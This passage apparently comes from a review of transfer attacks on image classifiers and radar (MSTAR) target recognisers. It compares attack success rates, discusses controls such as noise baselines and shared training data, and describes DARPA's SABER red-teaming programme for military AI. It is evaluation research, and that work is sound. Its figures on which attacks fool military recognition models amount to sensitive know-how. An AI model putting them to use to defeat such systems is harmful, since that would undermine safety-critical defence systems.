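The table shows average success rates for five of the seven attacks tested on photographs, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and three other ordinary networks as victims.

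| Attack | Any error, 16/255 | Any error, 4/255 | Chosen class, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

OPS ranks first in every test, but BFA falls from second to fourth at the smaller limit. With 500 images, the gaps between BFA, AWT and MEF are small enough that they could be due to chance. The surrogate also affects the success rate, since OPS reached 95.5% at 16/255 with a ConvNeXt surrogate instead of the ResNet-50.

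The MSTAR noise results support using a smaller limit for radar too. At 16/255, DF-UAP from the best surrogate succeeded 62.4% of the time, 2.3 times as often as noise. At 8/255 it succeeded 36.0% of the time, 4.2 times as often as noise, which is better evidence that the pattern itself matters. The noise control is still needed at 8/255, because noise alone fooled ShuffleNetV2 on 30% of images.

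Counting an attack as successful only when the model predicts a chosen class is a weaker control on MSTAR than on photographs. MSTAR has ten classes instead of 1,000, and models tend to assign disturbed images to a few of them. An attack that targets the BMP-2 class could therefore succeed often just by disturbing the image. A radar test should try every class as the target and report how often noise alone produces each one.

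Wang and colleagues also divide the transfer rate by the white-box rate on the same victim, so that transfer doesn't look poor just because the victim is hard to fool by any method. For example, PGD images made on a robust Swin transformer fooled a robust ViT 13.6% of the time, compared with 42.0% for images made on the ViT itself, a ratio of 32%. The ratio helps explain why an attack fails, but an attacker would care more about the 13.6% transfer rate.

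Peng and colleagues consider it misleading in radar studies to train the surrogate on the victim's data, but their main tests use a perturbation limit of 16/255. The four controls from Wang and colleagues would not detect shared training data. Shaya recommends testing with the vehicle blanked out to reveal whether the victim model classifies images by the ground, which neither of the other sets of advice would detect. A radar study would need all three kinds of control to show that an attack on the vehicle works without access to the victim model or its training data.

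### Official tests of military systems

Testing a deployed recogniser would avoid many of these problems. DARPA, which helped to fund MSTAR, has a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) for testing military AI. DARPA says that nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, says in DARPA's account of it that there is no well-developed way to assess systems already in use.

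SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will receive different amounts of information about the system under test, to show how access affects the result. Comparing results on one system in this way would be more useful than comparing white-box and black-box rates from different papers.

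AFCEA, a defence and intelligence association, describes a four-month planning stage, then nine months with four exercises. The exercises are to set baseline measurements for attackers and defenders, and include repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. Contractors have joined more recently. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, and in May Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

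DARPA appears to have published plans and contracts for SABER but no success rates. The programme may not cover SAR. A bidder's question in the FAQ lists colour cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle, and colour and thermal cameras on the drone.
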